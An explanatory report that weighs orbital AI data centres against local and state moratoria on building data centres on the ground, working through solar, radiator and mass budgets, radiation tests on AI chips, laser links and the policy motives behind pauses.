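# Orbital data centres and moratoria on building AI data centres on the ground: how to judge the case for each

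## The two proposals and the terms needed to judge them

Data centres are buildings full of computers that store and process data, and the largest new ones run artificial intelligence (AI). AI companies want more data centres than power grids can quickly supply or many towns will accept. By December 2026, two responses to this had led to official decisions in the United States. In November, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites, authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million computing satellites, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. On the ground, New York's governor had paused state environmental permits for the largest new data centres, and more than 300 local pauses were in force across 45 states, according to Hunter (2026), in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and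 Federal Policy*.

Neither decision shows that the idea behind it is sound. The FCC's licence lets SpaceX use certain orbits and radio frequencies, but it does not establish that the satellites would work or make a profit. A building pause, which the laws usually call a moratorium, gives officials time, and its value depends on how they use that time.

### Megawatts, training and inference

An AI data centre on the ground consists of racks of processors, plus the transformers, backup generators and chillers that keep them running. An orbital data centre puts the processors on a satellite or a group of satellites flying together. Solar panels replace the grid connection. Radiators, panels that shed heat as infrared radiation, replace the chillers, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away.

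Engineers size both kinds of data centre by electrical power, since power decides how many chips can run. The useful measure is IT power, the electricity that reaches the computers, excluding cooling and losses. A megawatt (MW) is a thousand kilowatts (kW), and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Nvidia's GB200 rack, a common unit of AI hardware, holds 72 processors and draws about 120 kW, so one megawatt runs about eight racks, or some 600 processors. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by the research group Forethought, puts the computing hardware for one gigawatt at $25.6 billion, which is $25.6 million per megawatt, or roughly $3 million a rack. Forethought assumes this hardware costs the same on the ground and in orbit, so the argument over location depends on everything else.

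Data centres vary widely in size. The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2025) estimated that a present-day hyperscale (very large) data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households. The largest under construction would use as much as 2 million households, and the largest that companies had announced as much as 5 million. The size at which a proposed pause applies also varies. In a June 2026 survey, the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) found state bills with thresholds of 1 MW in Virginia, 20 MW in Maine and 100 MW in Minnesota. New York's order applies above 50 MW. By the arithmetic above, a 1 MW threshold corresponds to about 600 AI processors and a 100 MW threshold to around 60,000, or somewhat fewer if the law also counts cooling.

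AI data centres do two kinds of work. Training builds a model. Thousands of chips work on one job for weeks or months, and they exchange partial results so often that a slow link anywhere delays the rest. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Each request needs only a small group of chips and a modest connection to the user.

The difference between training and inference matters to both proposals. Lasers between satellites carry far less data than the cables inside a training cluster, and Forethought expects that limit to confine orbital data centres to inference, at least early on. Brandon Karpf of the telecommunications company NTT doubts that they will suit even inference, arguing in Via Satellite's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Next Frontier of AI Infrastructure?* (2026) that customers would not put up with the delay. On the ground, training is easier to relocate because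 no user is waiting for an answer, so a developer who meets a pause in one county can train the same model in another.

### Low orbit, constant sunlight and the price of a kilogram

A low orbit is less than about 2,000 kilometres above the Earth. At 500 to 1,000 kilometres, a satellite circles the Earth in roughly an hour and a half, and on most such orbits it spends around a third of each circuit in the Earth's shadow. While it is in shadow, its computers must shut down or run on batteries, which are heavy.

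The dawn–dusk orbit avoids most of this because it passes close to the poles and follows the line between day and night. The Earth's bulge at the equator turns the plane of the orbit by about one degree a day, which matches the Earth's motion around the Sun. A satellite in this orbit therefore stays above that line and is in sunlight almost all the time. Forethought estimates that a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground.

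Near-constant sunlight would reach at most half of SpaceX's planned constellation, though accounts of orbital computing often imply that every satellite would get it. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed with the FCC, gives a representative layout with about 499,000 satellites in near-polar, sun-following orbits and about as many in orbits tilted only 30 degrees from the equator. At the planned altitudes, a satellite on a 30-degree orbit crosses the Earth's shadow on every circuit.

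Launch price, the dollars paid to put one kilogram into low orbit, is the other number the case for orbital data centres depends on. Forethought puts it at about $1,500 today and calculates that they would match the cost of ground-based ones at around $100. Google's engineers have set a threshold of under $200 by 2035, according to Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound*.

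A quoted launch price means little without mass per kilowatt, the kilograms of satellite needed for each kilowatt of IT power. If, for illustration, a satellite weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt, launch at $1,500 per kilogram would add $15 million per megawatt, more than half the cost of the computing hardware. At $100 per kilogram, it would add $1 million. A satellite three times as heavy would triple both figures.

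### The growth behind both proposals

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the standard figures for data centres' electricity demand. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts worldwide use at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030, around 3% of world demand. The agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 raised the 2030 figure to 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase.

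The terawatt-hour figures are annual totals, while builders describe data centres by their power draw in gigawatts. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year turns 485 TWh into an average draw of about 55 GW, and 1,000 TWh into about 114 GW. The world's data centres would therefore need nearly 60 GW more on average within five years. That increase gives a scale for judging both companies' offers to move computing into orbit and campaigns to stop its growth.

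Recent growth is fast enough to make such projections believable. Data-centre electricity use rose 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand rose 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The energy publisher Enlit reported from the same research that demand from AI-focused sites rose 50%. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects that year, and the IEA expected that spending to rise another 75% in 2026.

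Money is not the only constraint on getting a data centre running. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists other bottlenecks, including gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and the advanced packaging that joins chips together. A data centre in orbit needs no gas turbines or grid connection, but it needs the same memory and packaging as one on the ground. Orbital computing could therefore relieve a shortage of power but not a shortage of chips.

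Data centres and other projects seeking nearly 12 GW were waiting for grid connections in New York in May 2026, more than 8 GW of which had joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Such queues overstate what companies will build, because developers can file speculative requests. Governor Kathy Hochul proposes an insurance pool against that risk in her announcement, reproduced in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*.

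Local opposition also slows construction. In May 2026, more than 350 residents came to a town board meeting in Lysander, New York, to oppose a 300 MW data centre on a 120-acre site, and the board unanimously approved a six-month pause, the Rockefeller Institute of Government reported. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that voters across the country had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres by the day after the November midterms, 46 of them in favour of tighter controls. These results are a good guide to what a developer can expect where opponents have organised, but a poor guide to national opinion, because the votes took place only where the issue had already reached the ballot.

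### The case for orbit, and who makes it

The strongest case for orbital data centres is that a satellite in sunlight generates its own power, needs no grid connection, farmland, cooling water or zoning vote, and gets cheaper whenever rockets do. SpaceX told the FCC that fully reusable rockets would allow "unprecedented scale and speed compared to terrestrial buildouts", with less harm to the environment. Elon Musk, who runs the company, has predicted that space will be the cheapest place to put AI within two or three years.

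SpaceX has a commercial interest in making this case. It sells launches, it has owned the AI developer xAI since early 2026, and Forethought judges SpaceX's Starship to be the only rocket on course to reach the necessary launch prices. But SpaceX is also the world's most experienced satellite operator, with more than 10,000 satellites in orbit, so its commercial interest is not a reason to dismiss its engineering.

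Google has moved more cautiously. Its Project Suncatcher, announced in November 2025, would put its own AI chips on satellites in the dawn–dusk orbit, and a demonstration with the satellite company Planet is due in early 2027. Starcloud, a start-up, has launched a 60-kilogram satellite with a single Nvidia processor. It plans a constellation of 88,000 satellites and has described a 5 GW orbital data centre by 2035. That is less than a tenth of the growth in demand that the International Energy Agency projects for 2030.

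Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos, is another entrant. It filed comments on SpaceX's application, asking the FCC to state that the licence gives no right to particular bands of orbit. Its dispute with SpaceX is over room in space, and it does not oppose computing there.

Chinese organisations have probably gone furthest in flying a group of satellites for computing. Their Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 satellites in operation and has run Alibaba's language model Qwen3 in orbit. The European Union is studying the idea under the name ASCEND. None of the machines flown so far comes near the scale of a data centre on the ground.

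### The case for a pause, and its two motives

Supporters of a pause argue that developers file applications faster than governments can write rules, and that a data centre will draw power and water for many years after it opens, so officials should stop issuing permits until the rules exist. Under Governor Hochul's order, which follows this reasoning, state agencies have up to a year to study the effects on energy, water and air, and the pause ends when they finish the standards. Town and county governments make the same argument locally, usually after residents' groups have pressed them to.

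Some advocates think local action cannot be enough. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy organisation, argues in *Bans and Moratoriums* that a data centre connecting to the grid in one town can raise bills across a whole service region. It also describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affected the same people's air and water. The institute proposes a fixed-term national pause, during which states and utility regulators would write their rules. Food & Water Watch, an environmental campaign group, also wants a national halt, as do Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who would stop construction of AI data centres until national safeguards are in law.

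People may support the same pause for different reasons. One is to protect a local area's electricity bills, water, air, quiet and land. The other is to slow AI itself by limiting the computing power developers can use, because of what AI may do to jobs, politics or human safety. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez appeal to both reasons, while most town boards act only for their own residents.

What counts as success for a pause depends on the motive behind it. A pause can cause displacement, which means the project moves to another place instead of being prevented. This solves the problem for a town that wanted to protect its wells, though the next town may then face the same problem. For someone who wanted less AI computing in the world, displacement achieves nothing except perhaps some delay. The motive also affects how long a pause should last. A pause to write noise and water rules can end when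 a council adopts them, while a pause to slow AI has no natural end until governments agree on what would make AI safe enough to continue.

Orbital data centres divide the two camps. If they worked as promised, they would move computing somewhere else, as many residents want, but they would also let AI developers avoid any halt that applied only on the ground.

### The questions in order

Judging an orbital plan starts with physics. How large must the solar panels and radiators be for each kilowatt of IT power, and how much does the whole satellite weigh? Can AI chips survive the radiation, and can satellites exchange data fast enough for their intended work? Given the satellite's mass and the launch price, does computing in orbit cost less than computing on the ground? If so, how many gigawatts could rockets and chip factories deliver, and by what year? How would so many satellites affect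 other spacecraft, the upper atmosphere and astronomy?

The case for a pause depends first on the harms, including whether data centres raise electricity bills for ratepayers (the households and businesses that pay regulated rates) and how they affect water, air and noise nearby. It also depends on how much data centres bring in jobs and tax revenue. If the aim is to slow AI, the case must show that halting construction would do so. Other questions are which level of government can order a pause, on what terms, and what happened in places that tried one. Finally, a pause should be compared with conditions on building, which might protect people as well. One such condition is a large-load tariff, a set of electricity terms meant to make very large customers pay the costs they cause.

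## Working out the power, cooling and mass of an orbital data centre

A satellite with 100 kW of IT power carries slightly less computing than one Nvidia GB200 rack. It needs roughly 400 square metres of solar panel and 100 square metres of radiator, and readers can check both figures with simple arithmetic. Its mass is harder to establish because it depends on how light engineers can make hardware that nobody has yet flown at this size. SpaceX and independent analysts disagree mainly about the mass.

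### Sizing the solar array

Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts (W) to each square metre that faces the Sun. Cells that convert 22% of it to electricity yield 299 W. Gaps between the cells, wiring and heat reduce that by perhaps a tenth, to about 270 W. If pumps, lasers and steering add 10% to the computers' power use, the satellite must generate 110 kW to run 100 kW of computers. Dividing 110,000 by 270 gives 407 square metres of solar panels, about the size of a basketball court.

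Real arrays produce somewhat less power per square metre. According to the figures Forethought uses, Starlink V3, SpaceX's newest internet satellite, gets 50.4 kW from 257 square metres of array, or 196 W per square metre. At that rate, the example satellite would need 560 square metres.

Radiation also degrades solar cells, so an array has to start with spare capacity. Forethought assumes that cheap silicon cells of the kind Starlink uses lose 8% of their output a year and keep 66% after five years, so the starting array must be about 50% larger. Space-grade cells lose less than 0.2% a year but cost about a hundred times as much per watt. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, assumes a 15% loss over the satellite's life and a 25% overhead, and its result is equivalent to 564 square metres per 100 kW. A figure near 400 square metres per 100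 kW therefore describes a good array when new.

All of this assumes almost constant sunlight. The half of SpaceX's satellites planned for 30-degree orbits would spend around 35 minutes of each orbit in shadow. In sunlight, their panels must both run the computers and recharge the batteries. To allow for this, Turyshev multiplies the array's area by 1 + (1 − f)/(f × η), where f is the fraction of time in sunlight and η is the fraction of stored energy the batteries return. With f at 0.63 and η at 0.9, the array must be 65% larger, or about 670 square metres in the example.

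The batteries must supply 110 kW for 35 minutes, which is 64 kilowatt-hours. Spacecraft cells store around 200 watt-hours per kilogram, so 320 kg of cells would hold that much. But the batteries would go through nearly 30,000 cycles in five years, and draining them fully each time would ruin them. Turyshev gives a range of 30% to 80% for the share of the charge used in each cycle. If the cells also lose a fifth of their capacity with age, the batteries weigh between 500 and 1,300 kg.

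A data centre in a much higher orbit still needs batteries for eclipses. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where eclipses happen only in certain seasons but last up to 69 minutes. The batteries to cover them weigh 9.6 to 19.2 tonnes per megawatt.

### Getting rid of the heat

Computers in orbit need radiators even though space is cold, because a vacuum insulates, as it does in a vacuum flask. Without a radiator, a rack would soon overheat. SpaceX's *Starmind*, the web page for its planned constellation, has the line "Heat radiates freely into the vacuum of space". This is true in the sense that a radiator needs pumps but no chillers or fans. It still needs a large surface, and every square metre adds to the mass at launch.

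The other mistake is to think that cooling is impossible without air. Every object gives off heat as infrared radiation, in a vacuum as anywhere else, and the International Space Station has shed its heat this way for more than two decades. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the amount:

P = ε × σ × T⁴

Here P is the power in watts that each square metre of surface radiates, T is the surface temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273), and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect emitter's heat that the surface radiates at the same temperature. It is about 0.9 for white radiator paint.

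At 60 °C, or 333 K, a surface with emissivity 0.9 radiates about 628 W per square metre. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so each square metre of panel sheds about 1,250 W.

The panel also absorbs direct sunlight, sunlight reflected by the Earth, and the Earth's own infrared. Forethought subtracts 137 W per square metre for these. That is probably a little low, because its formula assumes the paint absorbs only 9% of the Earth's infrared, the same share as for sunlight. Paint absorbs infrared about as well as it emits it, and Turyshev treats sunlight and infrared separately. Correcting this adds nearly 50 W per square metre to the heat absorbed, so the panel sheds about 1,070 W per square metre net. Almost all the electricity on board ends up as heat, so the radiator must shed the full 110 kW, which takes about 100 square metres of panel.

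Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so temperature matters a great deal. The table applies Forethought's formula, with its own subtraction and an emissivity of 0.92, to the same 110 kW.

| Radiator temperature | Net heat shed per square metre of panel | Panel needed for 110 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 633 W | 174 m² |
| 40 °C | 866 W | 127 m² |
| 60 °C | 1,148 W | 96 m² |
| 80 °C | 1,485 W | 74 m² |
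| 150 °C | 3,208 W | 34 m² |

Raising the panel's temperature from 20 °C to 80 °C increases its absolute temperature by only a fifth but more than doubles the heat it sheds. Chips that can run hotter therefore need less radiator area. But heat flows only from hot to cold, so the radiator must stay cooler than the chips. Forethought notes that modern processors slow down at 83 to 85 °C and that coolant usually runs 15 to 25 degrees below the chip. It puts the practical ceiling for the coolant at 40 to 60 °C, so the example's 60 °C is at the top of that range.

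Turyshev's main case assumes a hotter radiator, at 77 °C, and needs 250 square metres of radiating surface per 100 kW, or about 125 square metres of panel if both faces radiate. At 60 °C his formula would require 30% more area. Besides the risk of slowing down, warmer chips leak more current and wear out sooner, according to *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*. A heat pump could make the radiator hotter than the chips, but Forethought judged it not worth the trouble.

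SpaceX has published enough about its first design, AI1, to test it against the same law. Elon Musk presented the satellite in June 2026, as Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026) reported. SpaceX lists 120 kW of average computing power and 150 kW at peak, and Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space* gives 110 square metres of liquid-cooled radiator. With 10% overhead, the average load comes to 1,200 W per square metre, which needs a panel at about 63 °C. That is demanding but believable. (If the 110 square metres counted both faces, the panel would have to run above 120 °C, which no current AI chip could stand.)

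In July Musk raised the figures for the satellite's power to an average of about 160 kW and a peak of about 250 kW with help from batteries, according to *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026), a blog post by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories. At that average, the original radiators would have to run at about 86 °C, which is hotter than the temperature at which the chips slow down. Either the radiators are now larger or the satellite will not sustain that average.

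### Adding up the mass

Engineers compare radiators by how much heat they shed per kilogram. The space station's radiators shed about 13 W per kilogram, and at that rate the example satellite would need 8.5 tonnes of radiator. Forethought expects new designs to reach 170 to 360 W per kilogram. Part of the gain comes from running hotter. The station keeps its ammonia coolant at about −40 °C, and a radiator at 20 to 40 °C sheds 2.5 to 3.3 times as much heat per square metre.

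The rest of the gain, a factor of roughly five to eight, must come from lighter panels, mostly by replacing metal with carbon fibre. Forethought's best evidence is ground-tested NASA hardware, which implies about 90 W per kilogram. Turyshev's radiator, which includes protection against punctures, works out at about 100 W per kilogram. Forethought's upper figure of 360 W per kilogram is best read as a target, because nobody has flown such panels at the size a data centre would need.

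The table below gives a light and a heavy mass budget for the 100 kW satellite in a dawn–dusk orbit. The solar figures are Forethought's, for an optimised array in the light budget and a Starlink-type array in the heavy one, both large enough to allow for five years of wear. The radiator figures assume 360 W per kilogram in the light budget and 90 W in the heavy one, and include the coolant loops. An Nvidia GB200 rack built for the ground weighs about 1.4 tonnes, or 11 kg per kilowatt. The light budget cuts that by 54%, Forethought's most optimistic assumption, and the heavy budget uses the full weight. The other rows use Turyshev's ranges.

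| Part | Light case (kg) | Heavy case (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar array | 930 | 1,930 |
| Radiator and coolant loops | 310 | 1,220 |
| Chips, rack and cold plates | 520 | 1,130 |
| Structure and deployment gear | 200 | 700 |
| Propulsion and propellant | 80 | 500 |
| Steering, electronics, lasers, shielding | 75 | 680 |
| Batteries | near 0 | near 0 |
| Margin for growth in design | 90 | 750 |
| Total | about 2,200 | about 6,900 |

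The mass per kilowatt is therefore between 22 and 69 kg. Both ends of this range are unlikely, since every part would have to be at its lightest or every part at its heaviest. For a satellite in a 30-degree orbit, the batteries and the larger array would add about a tonne even in the light case.

Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt, and his worked example of a cluster of 100 kW satellites comes to 49. Forethought does not highlight a total, but it can be worked out from its figures in two ways. In its conservative case, radiators weigh about 5.7 kg per kilowatt and make up 13% of the system's mass, which gives a total of 44 kg per kilowatt. It also equates 1,095 Starship flights with about 4 GW of computing, which at 150 tonnes a flight is 41 kg per kilowatt. Forethought is much more optimistic about orbital computing than Turyshev, so their agreement on roughly 40 kg per kilowatt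 is some evidence for that figure.

### SpaceX's figure of 100 kW per tonne

SpaceX has worked from a figure of 10 kg per kilowatt, which is about four times better. Its application, filed on 30 January 2026 according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), includes a scenario in which a million tonnes of satellites a year, "generating 100 kW of compute power per tonne", add 100 GW of computing annually (Zlatev, *SpaceX files to form Orbital Data Center with satellites in cluttered orbit*, 2026). TechRepublic's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Merges With xAI in $1.25T Deal* gives the same figure per tonne. SpaceX offered it to show how computing in orbit could grow, not as the specification of a particular satellite, and the company plans several versions of the hardware, according to the FCC's notice.

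Existing equipment is far too heavy. Forethought estimates that Starlink V3's solar array produces 91 W per kilogram, so 110 kW would need 1.2 tonnes of array, more than the whole mass budget for a 100 kW satellite. An unmodified GB200 rack would also exceed that budget on its own.

Even Forethought's most optimistic component estimates fall short of 100 kW per tonne. In a one-tonne, 100 kW satellite, the lightest solar array would weigh about 580 kg before any allowance for wear, and the lightest radiator about 310 kg. That leaves 110 kg for the computers, frame, thrusters and fuel, but a ground-built 100 kW rack weighs ten times as much. Reaching 100 kW per tonne would not break any physical law, but several parts would have to beat the most optimistic published estimates at once.

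SpaceX's first design, AI1, falls short of the scenario. SpaceX rates it at 70 kW per tonne, or about 14 kg per kilowatt, but it is unclear whether this refers to peak or average power. If the rating uses the original 150 kW peak, the satellite weighs about 2.1 tonnes, or 18 kg per kilowatt of average computing power.

The planned number of satellites per rocket gives another check on their mass. Basenor reports that each Starship should carry 30 to 50 of them. If a flight lifts 150 tonnes and mass sets the limit, each satellite weighs three to five tonnes, or 19 to 31 kg for every kilowatt of the 160 kW average. They could be lighter if the cargo bay fills up first. Achieving 19 to 31 kg per kilowatt would be considerable progress, since both independent estimates are about 40.

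SpaceX argues that it has already solved most of the problem. According to Quartz (2026), Musk says an AI satellite is easier to design than a Starlink because it is mainly solar cells, a radiator and laser links, without the elaborate antennas. TechSpot reports that the design borrows its solar arrays and thermal system from Starlink V3. Leaving out the antennas does save mass, but the heat load is much larger than any Starlink has handled, and Forethought expects the cooling and power distribution for dense racks of processors to need new engineering.

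The specifications are still changing. In October, Musk said each satellite would carry more than 250 kW of solar panels, about a fifth more than the space station produces (Jin, 2026, *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, on the Russian technology site iXBT). That size makes sense as an allowance for wear. If the cells lose 8% a year, a 250 kW array still produces about 180 kW after four years, just enough for 160 kW of computing and its overhead. The first prototypes are due to fly in early 2027. Knowing their launch mass and the average power their computers receive over several months would settle much of this argument.

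### One giant station or many satellites

At the opposite extreme in size, the start-up Starcloud proposed in 2024 a multi-gigawatt station with a central spine and a very large shared solar array. Rockets would bring up computing modules of about 40 MW each. The design was attractive for training because modules on one structure can exchange data through cables instead of the slower links between satellites.

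A 5 GW version of the example would need 125 modules, 20 square kilometres of solar panel when new and 5 square kilometres of radiator. At 40 kg per kilowatt, it would weigh 200,000 tonnes, more than 400 times as much as the International Space Station.

A station needs no more radiator per kilowatt than a single satellite does, and its radiators take up about a quarter of the area of its solar panels. A structure that can hold the panels could probably hold the radiators too, although sceptics often argue that radiators on this scale would be impossibly large. In the most pessimistic estimates Forethought found, radiators make up 60% of the mass, which would be the case if nobody improved on designs from the 1990s.

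Construction and damage are harder problems. Nobody has assembled anything comparable in orbit, and Forethought has doubts about the strength of such a large structure. It also found Starcloud's cost estimates too optimistic, but acknowledged that the company might have engineering solutions Forethought had not considered.

Debris matters more as the radiator grows. To calculate the expected number of punctures, Turyshev multiplies the rate of hits per square metre per year by the radiator's area and its years in service. A radiator 50,000 times larger than the example's would take 50,000 times as many hits, and a single shared coolant loop would have little chance of surviving. Engineers can divide the radiator into many loops with valves that isolate a leak, so the station loses capacity gradually instead of failing outright. The extra valves, sensors and pipes add mass.

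SpaceX, Google and Blue Origin have all chosen separate satellites, and Starcloud itself now plans a constellation. The drawback of splitting a data centre up is that each satellite needs its own thrusters, steering and electronics. One gigawatt takes 10,000 satellites of 100 kW or 1,000 of 1 MW. The larger satellites need fewer sets of this equipment, but losing one removes ten times as much computing.

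### Six conditions at once

An orbital data centre can pass each of these tests separately and still fail, because improving one figure often worsens another. Turyshev's main argument is that a design must meet six conditions together:

- **Power.** The array must still supply the whole load at the end of the satellite's life.
- **Eclipse recharge.** On any orbit that crosses the Earth's shadow, the array must also refill the batteries on every circuit.
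- **Heat.** The radiator must shed the full load, plus the heat it absorbs, at a temperature the chips can bear.
- **Communication.** The links to the ground must carry all the data that the work requires.
- **Utilisation.** The chips must spend most of their time on useful work.
- **Lifetime.** The satellites must survive long enough to deliver the computing that justified launching them.

Utilisation falls when faults interrupt a job, and how often they do so depends on radiation. Long jobs save their progress at intervals, which takes time, and a fault destroys half an interval's work on average. A satellite that spends one minute saving every hour, and has one fault a day that takes ten minutes to repair, loses about 4% of its computing time.

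The penalty for a short life is larger. If each satellite has a 10% chance of failing in any year, a fleet planned for five years delivers an average of 3.9 years of computing per satellite, so each year of computing needs 27% more hardware. With a 20% chance, the increase is 58%. Turyshev also considers the value that chips lose as better ones appear on the ground. If that loss is 20% a year on top of a 10% failure rate, the increase is 93%. At the 27% figure, a fleet that weighs 40 kg per kilowatt at launch effectively needs 51 kg per kilowatt to deliver the planned five years of computing.

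Improving one condition can worsen another, so if a proposal gives only its best figure for each, a single satellite may not be able to achieve them all. A hotter radiator can be smaller and lighter, but it shortens the life of the chips and may force them to slow down. More computing on each satellite spreads the mass of thrusters and steering over more kilowatts, but leaves less communication capacity per kilowatt. Faster pumps keep the chips cooler but use more electricity, which the array must supply and the radiator must shed as heat.

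Turyshev's six conditions apply in full only to satellites that compete with data centres on the ground. A satellite that processes images taken in orbit can send down results instead of raw pictures, so it needs much less communication. A computer aboard a satellite that already relays internet traffic can share its structure, steering and links. Turyshev expects both uses to succeed before general AI computing for customers on Earth, which SpaceX proposes and which has neither advantage.

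## Checking that chips can run and communicate in orbit

A satellite can have enough power and cooling for a rack of AI processors and still deliver little computing. Radiation causes errors in the processors' calculations, technicians can't go in to replace broken parts, and all results have to travel over a laser or radio link. Companies have begun to test how hardware copes with these problems in orbit, so far on a very small scale.

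### Two kinds of radiation damage

Low orbit exposes electronics to fast protons and other charged particles, which harm chips in two ways. Over years, the particles leave electric charge in a chip's insulating layers, which builds up until transistors leak current or switch wrongly. Engineers measure this accumulated dose of radiation in rads. A single particle can also cause an immediate fault, called a single-event effect, such as flipping a stored 0 to a 1 or freezing a processor until it restarts.

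Accumulated radiation dose wears chips out until they fail permanently. Radiation can also flip a bit, which leaves the chip intact but can spoil a training run. The chips constantly combine their partial results, so one wrong number can reach all of them within seconds. If the error-checking circuits catch the error, the run may have to restart from its last saved copy. If they miss it, training continues with a wrong value, which is called silent data corruption.

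Manufacturers make radiation-hardened chips, and Starlink satellites carry some. But hardened chips cost more, run slower and are several manufacturing generations behind, so *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for cheap AI computing in orbit. Most companies therefore plan to fly ordinary AI chips behind shielding and use software to handle the errors that radiation causes. Nvidia announced a space-rated module, the Space-1 Vera Rubin, in March 2026, according to Forethought.

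### Google's proton-beam test

The most detailed public evidence comes from Google's Project Suncatcher. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, 2025) put one of Google's Trillium AI chips (TPUs) and its host server in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis, and ran memory tests, computing tests and a language-model workload on the chip while the beam was on.

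The researchers estimated that a chip in the dawn–dusk orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium, would receive about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad in five years. The most sensitive part, the high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, began to behave abnormally after 2,000 rad, nearly three times the five-year dose. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose they tested on a single chip. Accumulated radiation should therefore not make a chip fail within five years in that orbit, though satellites higher up, closer to the inner radiation belt, would receive more.

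Ten millimetres of aluminium shielding weighs 27 kg per square metre, so a box of it around a GB200-sized rack would weigh about 240 kg. The satellite's walls and cold plates would provide part of that protection, but the light mass budget for a 100 kW satellite allows only 75 kg for shielding, steering, electronics and lasers together.

Bit flips are a more serious problem. The chip had one silent error for roughly every 17 rad, which means about nine a year in orbit. At one answer per second, the researchers estimate that this would corrupt roughly one answer in 3 million, which they consider probably acceptable for inference. They left the effect on training for further study. The memory also had one error that its correction codes could not repair for every 44 rad, or 3.4 a year per chip, and each of these halted the test. At these rates, a training run on 16,000 chips would have a silent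 error every four minutes and an uncorrectable memory error every ten minutes.

Stops like these are far rarer on the ground. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 Nvidia processors, or one every three hours. It traced 72 of them to memory. Google's beam results imply about 8,000 uncorrectable memory errors in orbit for the same number of chips over the same period. The chips differ, and good software could keep many of those errors from stopping the run. But if every error stopped the run and recovery took ten minutes, training would make almost no progress.

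*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends several protections against radiation errors: repeatedly scanning memory with error-correcting codes, running critical calculations more than once, saving progress often, and checking the output. It also suggests adjusting these protections to the radiation risk along the orbit, which makes sense because particle hits cluster over the South Atlantic and near the poles. Each protection takes up memory, time or power that the satellite could otherwise use for paying customers.

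The beam test did not measure every danger. At full strength, the beam delivered a five-year dose in under a minute, whereas a chip in orbit would absorb it slowly and would also have to withstand launch and temperature changes. The beam also consisted of protons, while cosmic rays include heavier nuclei that leave a much denser trail of charge and can short-circuit a chip.

### Replacing cables with lasers

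A training run spread over many satellites needs very fast links between them. Each chip in Google's ground clusters exchanges hundreds of gigabits per second (Gbps) with the others, while commercial lasers between satellites carry 1 to 100 Gbps for the whole satellite. The Suncatcher design calls for about 10,000 Gbps per link, enough for roughly thirty chips at 300 Gbps each.

Google proposes flying the satellites close together so that their laser links receive more light. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so halving the distance quadruples the power that arrives. The fast transceivers used in data centres need hundreds of microwatts of light, but a typical satellite link receives less than two microwatts at 5,000 km. Within a few hundred kilometres, enough light arrives for one beam to carry 24 channels, each a different colour, with a total capacity of 9,600 Gbps. At about a kilometre,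 a single telescope can be split to send several parallel beams, which carry more data.

The paper's example has 81 satellites in a cluster with a 1 km radius, 650 km above the Earth. Each satellite follows its own path, so the cluster changes shape twice per orbit without using fuel, and the distance between neighbours varies from about 100 to 200 metres. The Earth's bulge slowly pulls the pattern apart, but in the researchers' simulation a small adjustment to its shape cuts this drift to under 3 metres per second a year for each kilometre from the centre. Atmospheric drag, which can also push neighbours apart, needs further modelling.

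On a laboratory bench, Google used off-the-shelf parts to send 800 Gbps in each direction across a short gap between two fixed ends, about a twelfth of the target. In orbit, both ends would vibrate and move, and each would have to aim to within about a microradian, or 1 mm at a distance of 1 km. The researchers point out that existing satellite lasers already aim well enough over thousands of kilometres. Keeping the satellites in formation is probably harder, because no constellation has flown so many so close together.

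Inference can avoid the problem because a single large satellite could answer requests to a very large model by itself. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes one long satellite whose chips exchange 800 Gbps through half-metre copper cables. SpaceX's AI1, at 120 kW, could power about one GB200 rack, whose 72 processors have enough memory for a model with a trillion parameters.

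### What has flown

Google and Planet built a refrigerator-sized prototype satellite carrying four TPUs, which launched on 1 October 2026. At the end of that month, it answered its first prompt with a haiku, the first AI response from a TPU in orbit according to Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*. The prototype is simpler than the pair of laser-linked satellites that Google still plans to test with Planet in 2027.

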